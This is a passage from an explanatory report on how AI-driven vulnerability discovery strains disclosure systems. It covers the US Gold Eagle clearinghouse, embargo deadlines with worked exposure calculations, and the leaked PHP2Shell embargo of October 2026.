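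AI companies could take on some of this record-keeping. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who manages disclosure work at CISA, said in April that these companies should be better represented in the CVE program. An official at the EU's cybersecurity agency named Anthropic as a possible member of the group that assigns identifiers. Identifiers can take weeks or months to arrive, depending on who assigns them. A company with thousands of findings would save time by assigning its own, but it would still need someone else to confirm that the findings are real.

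The Project Glasswing figures from May 2026 give an idea of how many findings drop out between steps. Dividing the roughly 90 repairs by the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic and its partners said they had found would not give a valid repair rate, because the partners found many flaws in their own products and could fix them without a report from Anthropic. The gap between those 10,000 findings and Anthropic's 1,500 reports is still large, and Anthropic's manual checks are a likely cause.

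Open-source maintainers say AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them and that some are startlingly accurate, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nobody appears to have published a count, across many projects, of the reports that are false or repeat a known flaw. Heasley thinks AI is producing more reports that look credible, all of which need checking. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worry about validation is "probably a bit outdated," since organizations have learned to separate real flaws from nonsense when they use Mythos and similar models. Heasley and Lorenc may be describing different senders, since a company with a strong model and a testing pipeline sends better reports than someone using only a chatbot.

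If Lorenc is right, maintainers may have more work, because a volunteer can close a false report after checking it, while a true one requires a patch, tests and a release.

### An invented example

Suppose a coordination office receives 200 reports a week. Of these, 60 repeat flaws the office already knows about, 40 are false, and 100 describe new, real flaws. The office has 16 analysts who each spend 30 hours a week on reports, for a total of 480 hours. These numbers are invented, but the share of false reports among those that aren't duplicates, 40 in 140, is close to the share of candidates that OpenAI's pipeline could not reproduce.

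An analyst takes half an hour to compare each of the week's 200 reports with those on file, and four hours to verify each of the 140 that are not duplicates. Each of the 100 genuine flaws then takes one hour to rate and rank, and two hours to find and brief the vendor. One week's reports therefore need 100 + 560 + 100 + 200 = 960 hours, twice what the office has. It gets through 100 reports a week, so after ten weeks 1,000 are waiting.

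| Change | Hours needed for a week's reports | Reports handled per week | Backlog after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Compare reports in half the time | 910 | 105 | 945 |
| Verify in half the time | 680 | 141 | 588 |
| Rate and rank in half the time | 910 | 105 | 945 |
| Brief vendors in half the time | 860 | 112 | 884 |

Faster verification shrinks the backlog most because verification uses the most hours. A working proof of concept from the finder, or a program that runs it automatically, saves the office more time than any improvement to its filing. The table understates the value of deduplication because the office already does it. If the analysts stopped, they would save 100 hours of comparing reports each week but spend 240 hours re-verifying flaws.

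But the vendors have a queue as well. Suppose they can fix 30 flaws a week between them. Half of all reports are genuine, so in ten weeks the original office sends them 500 flaws, of which they fix 300 and leave 200 open. The office with faster verification sends them 706 and leaves 406 open. Its own backlog is 412 reports smaller than the original office's, but the vendors' backlog is about twice as large. This may still be an improvement, since a vendor who knows about a flaw can at least warn customers. But a clearinghouse could report excellent figures for its own work while the number of known, unpatched flaws kept rising.

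Ranking determines which reports are in the backlog but hardly changes its size. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 reports that arrive in ten weeks describe flaws that attackers would use immediately. An office that works in order of arrival reaches about 20 of them. If analysts first spend six minutes looking over each new report, the extra work takes 20 hours a week and lengthens the backlog to about 1,040. If that quick look catches nine in ten of the urgent reports, the office handles at least 36 of the 40. This example supports the request for "ruthless prioritization" that Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, made at the Black Hat security conference in August, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

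### Executive Order 14409

Section 2 of the order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the defense of computer systems. The Defense Department and the committee responsible for national security systems have 30 days to prioritize their own cyber defense, and CISA must issue directives for civilian agencies and help others get defensive tools. The White House budget office must look for existing grant money that could go to developers of AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, and the federal personnel office must expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists. Section 3 sets up a voluntary process for testing advanced models before release. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers and contains no exception for good-faith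 security researchers.

Section 2(d) creates the clearinghouse. Within 30 days, the Secretary of the Treasury had to form it "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure." The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse has three tasks:

- to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning for software flaws, so that different teams don't spend their time searching the same code
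- to discover flaws and validate them
- to coordinate and prioritize repairs and the distribution of patches

These tasks only partly match the House members' first request. Under Section 2(d), the clearinghouse looks for flaws itself as well as acting as a coordinator. The section doesn't mention receiving reports from outsiders, disclosing flaws to the public, or protecting exploit code while a vendor works on a fix, so the agencies had to add a way to receive and disclose reports when they built the system.

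Agencies must also carry out the order with money Congress has already given them. The grant search covers tools that detect flaws, though people to fix flaws are in shorter supply. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a maintainer or finder whose report sits in the clearinghouse for months would have no claim under it.

### From submission to a case

The White House (2026) announced the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline in the order. It said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and prioritize vulnerabilities and would rely on the government's "existing authorities and resources". According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official told reporters that the system would stop people from wasting effort on the same flaws, and that a team of government and industry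 engineers would then triage, prioritize and fix what remained.

Reports of AI-found flaws probably go first to Gold Eagle, which CISA described a month after the launch as a separate piece of software that does the initial sorting before a case begins in VINCE. According to ExecutiveGov, Gold Eagle takes in the reports, validates them and removes duplicates. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE, where CISA's usual rules apply. At the launch, officials had said that anyone with a flaw to report could submit it through VINCE. CISA's later account is probably the better guide because it is more specific and comes from the agency that handles the cases.

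If an AI company's model found the missing length check in the invented library, the company could report it to Gold Eagle. The software would look for earlier reports of the same flaw and test whether the flaw is real. Once a case existed, a coordinator would contact the two volunteers, and they would write the patch as before. Gold Eagle could spare them duplicate and false reports, but they would have the same amount of repair work unless the engineers the official mentioned helped with the patch.

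Finders still have to decide which channel to use. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that CISA's guidance is to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure. The distinction makes sense for a batch of 1,000 machine-written reports, but it is less clear for a researcher who finds one flaw with a model's help, checks it by hand and writes the report personally, as many researchers presumably now do.

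The system changed again on 17 September, when CISA launched VINCE-NT, a replacement that it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). The original VINCE had run at Carnegie Mellon since 2020 with CISA's sponsorship. CISA says the new platform has clearer reporting fields and partly automates the publishing of advisories. People could keep using the old portal for a time, but since 17 November all reports to CISA have had to go through VINCE-NT. CERT/CC still accepts reports separately, and its notice about the change does not mention Gold Eagle.

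### Treasury or CISA

The House members had wanted CISA, which already coordinated disclosure, to lead. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, agreed and pointed out to Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given CISA this role. He said the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry instead of recreating its work elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long experience of disclosure programs, based her argument on trust. She said researchers, maintainers and vendors have worked with CERT/CC for decades and know people at CISA, while the Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships."

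The order does not explain why it puts the Treasury in charge. One possible reason, according to Cybersecurity Dive, is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. In the launch statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mainly about protecting financial institutions, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* said the department's statements suggested that the clearinghouse would concentrate on finance at first. The Treasury knows the banks, which had many new findings and the means to act on them. This would be a good reason for it to run a clearinghouse for banks, but Gold Eagle also covers open-source code that hospitals and water systems use.

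The arrangement may matter less in daily work than the argument suggests. CISA says it helps run the clearinghouse, and accepted reports become cases on CISA's platform. Problems would arise if the two agencies disagreed, for example over whether analysts should first check a flaw in banking software or one in hospital equipment. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage Gold Eagle with contributions from the other agencies, which implies that the Treasury would settle such disagreements.

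### Objections and replies

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that the clearinghouse "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck." He said every security team he had worked with had more repairs to make than it could complete, even before AI added to the list. He pointed to CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which has over 1,600 entries with mandatory deadlines that federal agencies are missing. Coordination, he said, does not create engineers or the downtime needed to install patches. Gunter Ollmann of the testing firm Cobalt was more welcoming, because duplicate scanning takes up analysts' time that could go into repairs. But he thought most programs fail at setting priorities and reaching the right owner.

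Krell is right that sorting reports is no substitute for fixing flaws, and the invented example shows how the backlog can move to the vendors. But his argument is weaker for open-source projects than for the corporate security teams he describes. The volunteers in the example have to check each report before they can fix anything, so a clearinghouse that did the checking would give them more time for repairs. Lorenc doubted that Gold Eagle was needed for validation, but he saw a role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it.

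Critics also doubt that the clearinghouse can coordinate much of the world's scanning. Moussouris said deconfliction "only works on the people inside the tent," and researchers elsewhere will scan what they like and write directly to maintainers. Other people patched flaws of the same type during the same ten days as OpenAI's kernel scan, which suggests how much can happen outside a single program. Moussouris thought stopping government agencies from duplicating one another's scans would be a more realistic aim.

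The administration has not identified the companies that take part in Gold Eagle, though Anthropic has said that it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Ollmann said that defenders need to know who participates and how the models rank severity before they can tell whether Gold Eagle changes their own risk. There may be good reasons to keep some names confidential, since a list of participants could show attackers where to look. That would not explain why the ranking method should be secret, and the government has not publicly justified withholding either the names or the method.

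Companies may also hesitate to report flaws that have no fix. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about what protection a company would get in return for reporting voluntarily. Officials have said that Gold Eagle depends on the liability protections of the 2015 Information Sharing Act, which, at the time of the launch, was due to expire on 30 September. The Record reported that, a month before the launch, the administration had forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline for several weeks over security worries. An AI developer might therefore reasonably wonder whether a report about its model's skill at finding flaws could later count against the model.

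Industry had started similar programs before Gold Eagle opened. The Linux Foundation created Akrites, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, to help the open-source community find and handle flaws. Chainguard started Athena, which also focuses on open-source software, with partners that include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat have a third program, Lightwell. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, said it was unclear why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could put more resources into existing structures. Stamos said, "There's no need for the government to step in here." His company sells security for AI-written code, so he has some interest in private solutions.

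CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private and community efforts and does not replace them, but this doesn't settle how the programs will work together. If Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle each remove duplicates only from their own reports, maintainers could still receive three reports of the same flaw. To prevent this, the programs would have to compare reports, which would mean sharing details of unfixed flaws. Lorenc said the people behind the industry programs hoped to cooperate with the government and expected "some flowchart about who you tell in what order." He doubted that finders would go to Gold Eagle first, and thought they would use it when they knew a flaw needed national coordination.

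Staffing may limit Gold Eagle even if everyone cooperates. In August, Moussouris said that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts to run a program this size. Cybersecurity Dive warned that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for a human reader. Carnegie Mellon's institute answered in part that automation and AI would analyze and prioritize reports before they reached the analysts. In the invented example, this would help a lot if the automation could verify flaws, and much less if it could only sort them. The move to VINCE-NT appears to shift more of the work from CERT/CC to CISA, so CISA's staffing now matters too. Stamos said that the Trump administration had hollowed out the agency and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. The order's hiring provision may eventually help, but it does not reserve any specialists for the clearinghouse.

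Gold Eagle also has no obvious budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published five days before the launch, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027. The Treasury presumably prepared its budget before the order, and agencies can redirect existing funds, so the lack of a request does not prove a shortage. But without one, Congress could not look up how much the administration planned to spend or how many analysts that would pay for.

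A central collection of unpatched flaws would also attract spies and criminals. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects when they could hit "the bug jackpot all in one place." The Congressional Research Service made a similar point about sensitive data concentrated in federal systems. Officials said in July that they were building a way to share the flaws with the people who need them without leaks, but they gave no public details. In November, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, took some systems offline after a cyber incident (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury’s FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*), though nothing public connects the incident with Gold Eagle.

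VINCE has held reports of unpatched flaws since 2020, so the danger of a break-in already exists to some extent. It grows with the number of flaws stored and the time they stay there. An office does need to collect some reports in one place to find duplicates. But a backlog of 1,000 unread reports would give an intruder a list of possible targets before the reports had helped any vendors. Having too few analysts would therefore make a clearinghouse less secure as well as slower.

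Moussouris advised the government in August to record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped." As of December 2026, neither the Treasury nor CISA appears to have published how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many were false or duplicates, how long vendors waited to hear about genuine flaws, or how many flaws they had patched as a result. The official claims date from the launch and the weeks after it, and they describe the system's purpose. An increase in patches this autumn would be hard to credit to Gold Eagle because AI companies, Akrites and Athena were also working on open-source software during those months.

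## When to publish a flaw and when to wait

While a report waits at Gold Eagle or in a maintainer's inbox, most people who run the software do not know about the flaw. The House members did not specify how long this secrecy should last. Finders set the period themselves, and the customary 90 days dates from a time when few people could find a serious flaw or turn a patch into an exploit. AI models now help with both, which makes long embargoes and publication riskier. Someone else is more likely to find the same flaw during a long embargo, and attackers need less time to exploit a flaw once it is published.

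### What early publication can achieve

Supporters of early publication argue that users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, which is true if they can do something useful without a patch. On 23 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of the world's websites use, disclosed CVE-2026-115560, which they did not plan to fix until their regular November release. In the PHP project's *News Archive* (2026), they advised site owners to switch off a setting that tracks upload progress. An attacker could exploit the flaw only on sites with an unusual combination of settings and code, and the owners of those sites could protect them almost four weeks before the patch arrived. The invented file library has no such setting. A hospital can't stop opening compressed files, and it may not know which of its products contain the library.

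Publication can also push vendors to act. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled this effect in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a vendor pays the full cost of writing a patch quickly but bears only part of its customers' losses from an attack, so it patches later than would be best for society. A public body can correct for this by threatening to publish sooner than the vendor would like. A short deadline becomes more attractive when some users can work around the flaw, but total losses can still rise because early publication harms the users who have no workaround.

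A later study by Arora, Telang and two colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is good evidence that companies respond to pressure, at least if they have engineers they can move from other work. A group of volunteers has few people to move, and a shorter deadline doesn't give them more hours to work. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's upkeep, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Between July and late October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 CVE records and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026).

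### How often two people find the same flaw

The remaining argument for early publication is that somebody else may already know about the flaw. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined just over 200 zero-day exploits from a private group's collection and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, looked for duplicates among more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. It estimated that a second party finds 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year.

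The rates differ largely because the researchers studied different flaws. The flaws in the RAND collection belonged to people who profit when nobody else finds them, and Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only once it became public. Herr and colleagues studied programs that many people search at the same time, often for a reward, and whose developers record duplicate reports, so their rate applies better to a popular browser than to an obscure library. Neither team could count a flaw that two attackers found and both kept quiet, so both rates may be too low.

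The risk that someone else finds a flaw during an embargo can be calculated from the yearly rate. If the chance of a second finder is 15% over a year and the risk is the same every day, the hazard rate λ is −ln(1 − 0.15), or about 0.163 per year. The chance that someone else finds the flaw within t days is then 1 − e^(−λt/365), which is about 4% for a 90-day embargo. With the RAND rate of 5.7% a year, it is about 1.4%.

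| Length of embargo | Chance of a second finder at 15% a year | Chance at ten times that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.3% | 3% |
| 45 days | 2% | 18% |
| 90 days | 4% | 33% |

The last column is a guess at how AI might change the rate, since nobody appears to have measured its effect across many flaws. If the guess is right, when a finder keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, there is a one in three chance that someone else knows about it too. The chance that an attacker knows is lower, because the second finder may be another honest researcher.

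The best-documented recent case is a pair of PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that became public in October 2026. PHP limits how much memory each web request may use. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that when a request reaches the limit, the engine stops its current work and jumps to its cleanup code, sometimes leaving half-built data behind. The cleanup code treats that data as complete. In the first flaw, CVE-2026-109618, an attacker can use this error to run commands on the server without logging in, by sending a carefully built request. In the second, CVE-2026-109619, PHP keeps a reference to memory it has already released, and a later request may use it.

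A developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed signs of the first problem in 2024. Nobody knew of a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking existing programs or letting attackers crash servers. The security team wanted consensus but could not agree on a fix, @IT reported.

On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP at the Foundation's request. The audit was part of a program in which human experts review what AI models find in open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) had announced the program in June. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a working attack. OpenAI's own researchers identified the same cause that day, and the PHP team made the repair its top priority.

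Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found a flaw in PHP while investigating other software. Sagi Tzadik, a researcher there, asked an AI agent whether a known WordPress weakness also worked against Drupal, another program for running websites. Eight hours later, the agent reported that the weakness did not work against Drupal, but that it had found a problem in PHP itself, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays an account from TIME. Tzadik first assumed the model was wrong. Wiz confirmed the flaw after several days of checking and reported it to PHP on 24 August.

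At the 15% yearly rate, the chance of a second finder in the 13 days between Calif's report and Wiz's would have been about 0.6%. Even at ten times the hazard, it would have been under 6%. The case therefore suggests that AI has raised the rate, but doesn't show by how much. People heard about these flaws partly because several teams had found them, and flaws with a single finder get less attention. Calif and OpenAI were also hardly independent, since they worked in the same program with the same tools. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes the consultant Daniel Card as saying that a human decided where Calif should look, building on the earlier bug. Wiz is the stronger example of rediscovery, though accounts of its work differ. OpenAI credited Wiz with finding both flaws independently, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical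 PHP Flaws*, while @IT describes Wiz's report as an additional line of attack.

The PHP history also casts doubt on the assumption that the hazard is constant. For about two years after the first signs, nobody is known to have worked out an attack, and then two groups managed it within weeks. Tzadik said the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one," according to WIRED, as relayed by The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. If the risk rises when a better model appears, the age of a report is a poor guide to how dangerous the bug is. After each major model release, maintainers may need to recheck old bugs that looked too hard to exploit.

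### What attackers learn from publication and from patches

The House members wrote in their letter, published by Rep. Latta's office, that information useful to defenders "can also help attackers if released too broadly." The danger is greatest before a patch exists. The time between disclosure and attack had already shrunk before models like Mythos Preview. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, calculated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. The security company VulnCheck found that 32% of the exploited flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2025 showed signs of attack on or before the day their CVE record appeared. Both figures cover only exploited flaws. Attackers ignore most published flaws, so a typical one carries much less risk than these numbers suggest.

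A patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, but by then users can protect themselves. Temporary defenses can reveal a flaw too. The network company Fastly points out in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that when a provider blocks certain requests, outsiders can test which ones get through and infer what the provider is trying to stop. Fastly wrote this to criticize a competitor, but the reasoning is sound.

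Some finders therefore hold back the technical details for several weeks after a patch appears. Suppose users patch half of the remaining systems every 30 days, so the share still unpatched after s days is 2^(−s/30). If an exploit appears on day t, the average system will be exposed for (30/ln 2) × 2^(−t/30) days. That is about 42 days for an exploit on day 1 and about 22 for one on day 30, so delaying the exploit by a month would roughly halve the exposure.

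The speed of patching matters even more in this calculation. If users patched half of the remaining systems every seven days, an exploit on day 1 would leave systems exposed for only about nine days on average. The calculation assumes that everyone patches eventually, which understates the exposure because some owners never do. It also assumes that attackers can reach every vulnerable machine as soon as they have an exploit, which overstates it.

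When attackers can use AI to build an exploit in a day, publishing an unpatched flaw does more harm than before. But once a patch is out, they can build the exploit from the patch, so withholding the written details for another month protects few people. It may even hurt defenders, who could use those details to test their systems or look for signs of a break-in.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla questioned the value of finding flaws at all. If a program contains many flaws, removing one barely reduces the number left for attackers. If attackers were unlikely to find that flaw themselves, publishing it leads to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Rescorla found little evidence in the records available at the time that the number of remaining flaws was falling.

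Higher rediscovery rates weaken this argument, because attackers are more likely to find and use a flaw that defenders leave alone. It is less clear that the supply of flaws is shrinking. On 19 November 2026, a month after the PHP2Shell patches, the PHP team fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The security firm Depthfirst used AI to find one of the critical flaws. All 18 required unusual settings or setups, which may be an early sign that the easiest targets are gone. Jake Williams of Hunter Strategy expects more old bugs to surface but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit."

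### Publishing before the patch is ready

An invented example can help readers weigh the arguments. A finder reported the file library's flaw 45 days ago, and the two volunteers expect to finish the patch on day 60. Suppose that if the finder publishes now, 30% of users can switch the library off and attackers immediately target the rest. Over the 15 days until the patch, the average system is then exposed for 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 days.

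If the finder waits, someone else may find the flaw during those 15 days. At ten times the historical rate of rediscovery, the chance is about 6.5%. Even if the second finder is always an attacker who strikes every system at once, the attack would come about halfway through the period on average, leaving systems exposed for about 7.5 days. A 6.5% chance of that averages out to about half a day of exposure, so waiting is better by a factor of about 20.

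The answer changes if attackers already have an exploit. Waiting then leaves every system exposed for 15 days, while publishing lets 30% of users protect themselves. Evidence of an attack therefore matters more to the decision than a tenfold change in the rediscovery rate. The extent of the attacks also matters, because a spy who uses the exploit against two targets does less damage than the thousands of criminals who might read about it.

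This calculation leaves out how vendors respond to deadlines. It would always favor waiting a little longer for a patch that is "nearly ready," so vendors would have little reason to meet the deadline. Sticking to a deadline may do harm in one case but speed up patches in many later ones.

### The deadlines that finders use

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor does so, the team normally holds the technical details for another 30 days. If there is no patch, it publishes on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the vendor is about to finish. The deadline drops to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. Under a policy it began testing in 2025, Project Zero also names the vendor and product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

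By default, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after it is reported, whether or not a patch exists. It may move the date if attackers are using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious, or if the repair requires changes to a technical standard. Anthropic's limit is 135 days: 90 for the repair and 45 more before it releases the details.

OpenAI takes a looser approach. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company and its AI systems find in other people's software. When OpenAI introduced Aardvark, its code-checking agent, in October 2025, it said it had chosen collaboration over rigid timelines that can pressure developers. Flexible timing suits volunteers who respond to reports and do what they can, but it gives OpenAI less influence over a company that would rather ignore a report than a fixed deadline would.

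The PHP team took 71 days to release a patch after Calif's report. CERT/CC's default deadline would have expired on 25 September, a week after OpenAI reported another line of attack, although CERT/CC could have granted an extension. The 90-day deadlines used by Project Zero and Anthropic would have expired on 9 November. OpenAI said the repair took a long time because it required major changes to the PHP engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

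Tom's Hardware has suggested that AI-driven scanning makes the usual 90-day disclosure window pointless. For PHP, a much shorter deadline would have meant publishing an attack on most of the world's websites before anyone had a safe fix. The 90-day window seems harder to justify for a one-line fix, such as adding the missing length check in the file library. A deadline based on how hard the flaw is to fix would suit both cases better, but someone would have to judge the difficulty, and the vendor has an interest in exaggerating it.

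Project Zero's early announcements should also be reconsidered. If a public notice reveals that a named product has a serious flaw, people with strong models know where to search, and they may have almost three months to find it. Calif, with an earlier bug as a clue, found its attack 12 days after it started on PHP.

### How the PHP embargo broke

About 15 people from several companies worked on the PHP repair almost daily for weeks, without contracts, according to UA.News. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI said it and its partners also involved ONCD, CISA and the White House's Super Intelligence Force. That list does not include Gold Eagle, though CISA may have handled the case through it. Linux distributions received the patches in advance so that their updates would be ready. The plan was to publish everything on 22 October at 14:00 UTC.

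The table combines the PHP Foundation's account, reported in *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (Mynavi News, 2026), with findings from Amazon's cloud business, quoted in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026). The Cloudflare time comes from The Vanguard USA.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries a PHP2Shell exploit on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers |
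| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread on a forum and social media, with a wrong severity score |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces the release and moves it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest proof-of-concept exploit that Amazon found that day appears |
| 21 October, about 05:00 | Cloudflare turns on firewall rules against the known attacks |
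| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes ready-made software images that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the patches and the details |

One of the leaks came from a self-employed consultant who posted the CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News to alert others who follow PHP's releases. He later apologized and said that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. In August, PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had pointed out that GitHub's private reporting system has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date. Maintainers and finders have to agree on the date themselves, and anyone who passes the news on has to remember to mention it.

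The PHP project's notice of 20 October was a compromise between publishing the flaw and staying silent, giving the severity and release time but no technical details. The developers also said they might release earlier if the details became public or if "evidence of active exploitation" appeared, according to TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026). Site owners had 18 and a half hours to prepare. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised them to list every machine that ran PHP, find out who was responsible for updating it, and check for versions that PHP no longer supported. Such short notice gives attackers little time to search for the flaw, and owners can do much of this work without knowing what the flaw is.

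Chainguard released the fixed program more than six hours before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation said this let attackers analyze the fix while most users still had no patch. Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologized but defended the decision, saying attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Others disputed this, and Lorenc conceded that the evidence needed to justify breaking an embargo is a "gray area," according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, which relays an interview with POLITICO.

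The timeline partly supports Lorenc. Amazon found an exploit that predated Chainguard's release by almost six hours, so Chainguard cannot have been its source. The attempt on 17 October came even earlier, though Amazon could not say how the attacker had obtained the exploit. According to Tom's Hardware, Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's executive director, said nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. Both accounts can be true if Amazon spotted the attempt only when it looked back through its records. The attempt was also made on a decoy, so it was not a break-in.

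Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, having one company release patched images early was a poor response. It protected people who use Chainguard's images but gave attackers a fixed version to study. Everyone else still had to wait for the PHP project, the only party that could have released the fix to everyone sooner.

Cloudflare's early rules raise a milder form of the same problem. Fastly seems to have had them in mind when it accused an unnamed vendor of effectively disclosing the flaw. But Cloudflare offered the rules to all its customers, including non-paying ones, and an exploit was already circulating by then. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company had seen thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. Many sites therefore had some protection when they needed it, though attackers could also probe the rules. Fastly and Cloudflare compete for customers,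 which is a reason to discount what each says about the other.

### What site owners did

The PHP developers offered some temporary settings but warned that these blocked only particular methods of attack. For owners who could not patch immediately, the only reliable defense was to disconnect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged them to consider it, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) reported similar advice from the NSA. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut down its economic data site, and the Dutch government and London's Metropolitan Police took services down. Australia's cyber agency disconnected the website that carried its own advice on the flaws, ITPro reported.

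Users can protect themselves without a patch if they are willing to take the affected service offline. A statistics site can be offline for a day without much harm, but taking a hospital's patient records offline may do more harm than an attack would. The hospital's managers would have to decide without knowing how likely an attack is.

Attack attempts rose from tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after the announcement to hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then to millions. About three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administrative pages were open to the internet. Some experts thought the threat had been overblown. According to Tom's Hardware, an attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target, so a lab demonstration is hard to repeat on millions of different servers.

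That judgment may have come too early. The security company Check Point traced attacks on its own network gateways back to 30 October, nine days after the patch. The attackers installed backdoors and used destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that suspected China-linked hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government. These known intrusions came after owners could have patched, so the leak seems to have caused less damage than attacks in the weeks after the release, though earlier break-ins may still come to light.

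By 19 November, 29 days after the release, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked the patch, according to figures from the scanning company Censys cited by Cybernews. If users patched half of the remaining systems every 30 days, 51% would have been unpatched by then. The close match is partly luck, since outside scanners often rely on version numbers, which proved unreliable after PHP2Shell, and Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives estimates of only two to more than five million exposed machines. Patching may also slow down, because nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions the project no longer supported. The project released source code fixes for three of those versions, but anyone running them would have to build the software themselves or find a supplier to do it.

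OpenAI has since proposed a wider disclosure framework in which maintainers, AI developers, security companies and agencies would check flaws and prepare defenses together, MeriTalk reported. Most of these groups already took part in the PHP repair, but they had no agreed standard for how much evidence of an attack justifies early publication, and no one had the authority to apply one to everyone. The PHP project could reschedule its own release but could not make Chainguard follow the new time, and Amazon's evidence from 17 October became public only after the patch was out.

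## Who may see the details of an unpatched flaw

The PHP embargo leaked partly through a consultant who was not involved in the repair. In their fourth request, the House members asked for a rule on who should have which details of an unpatched flaw. The rule has three levels in the text Rep. Latta's office published: public, affected vendors or vetted defenders only, and restricted government channels.

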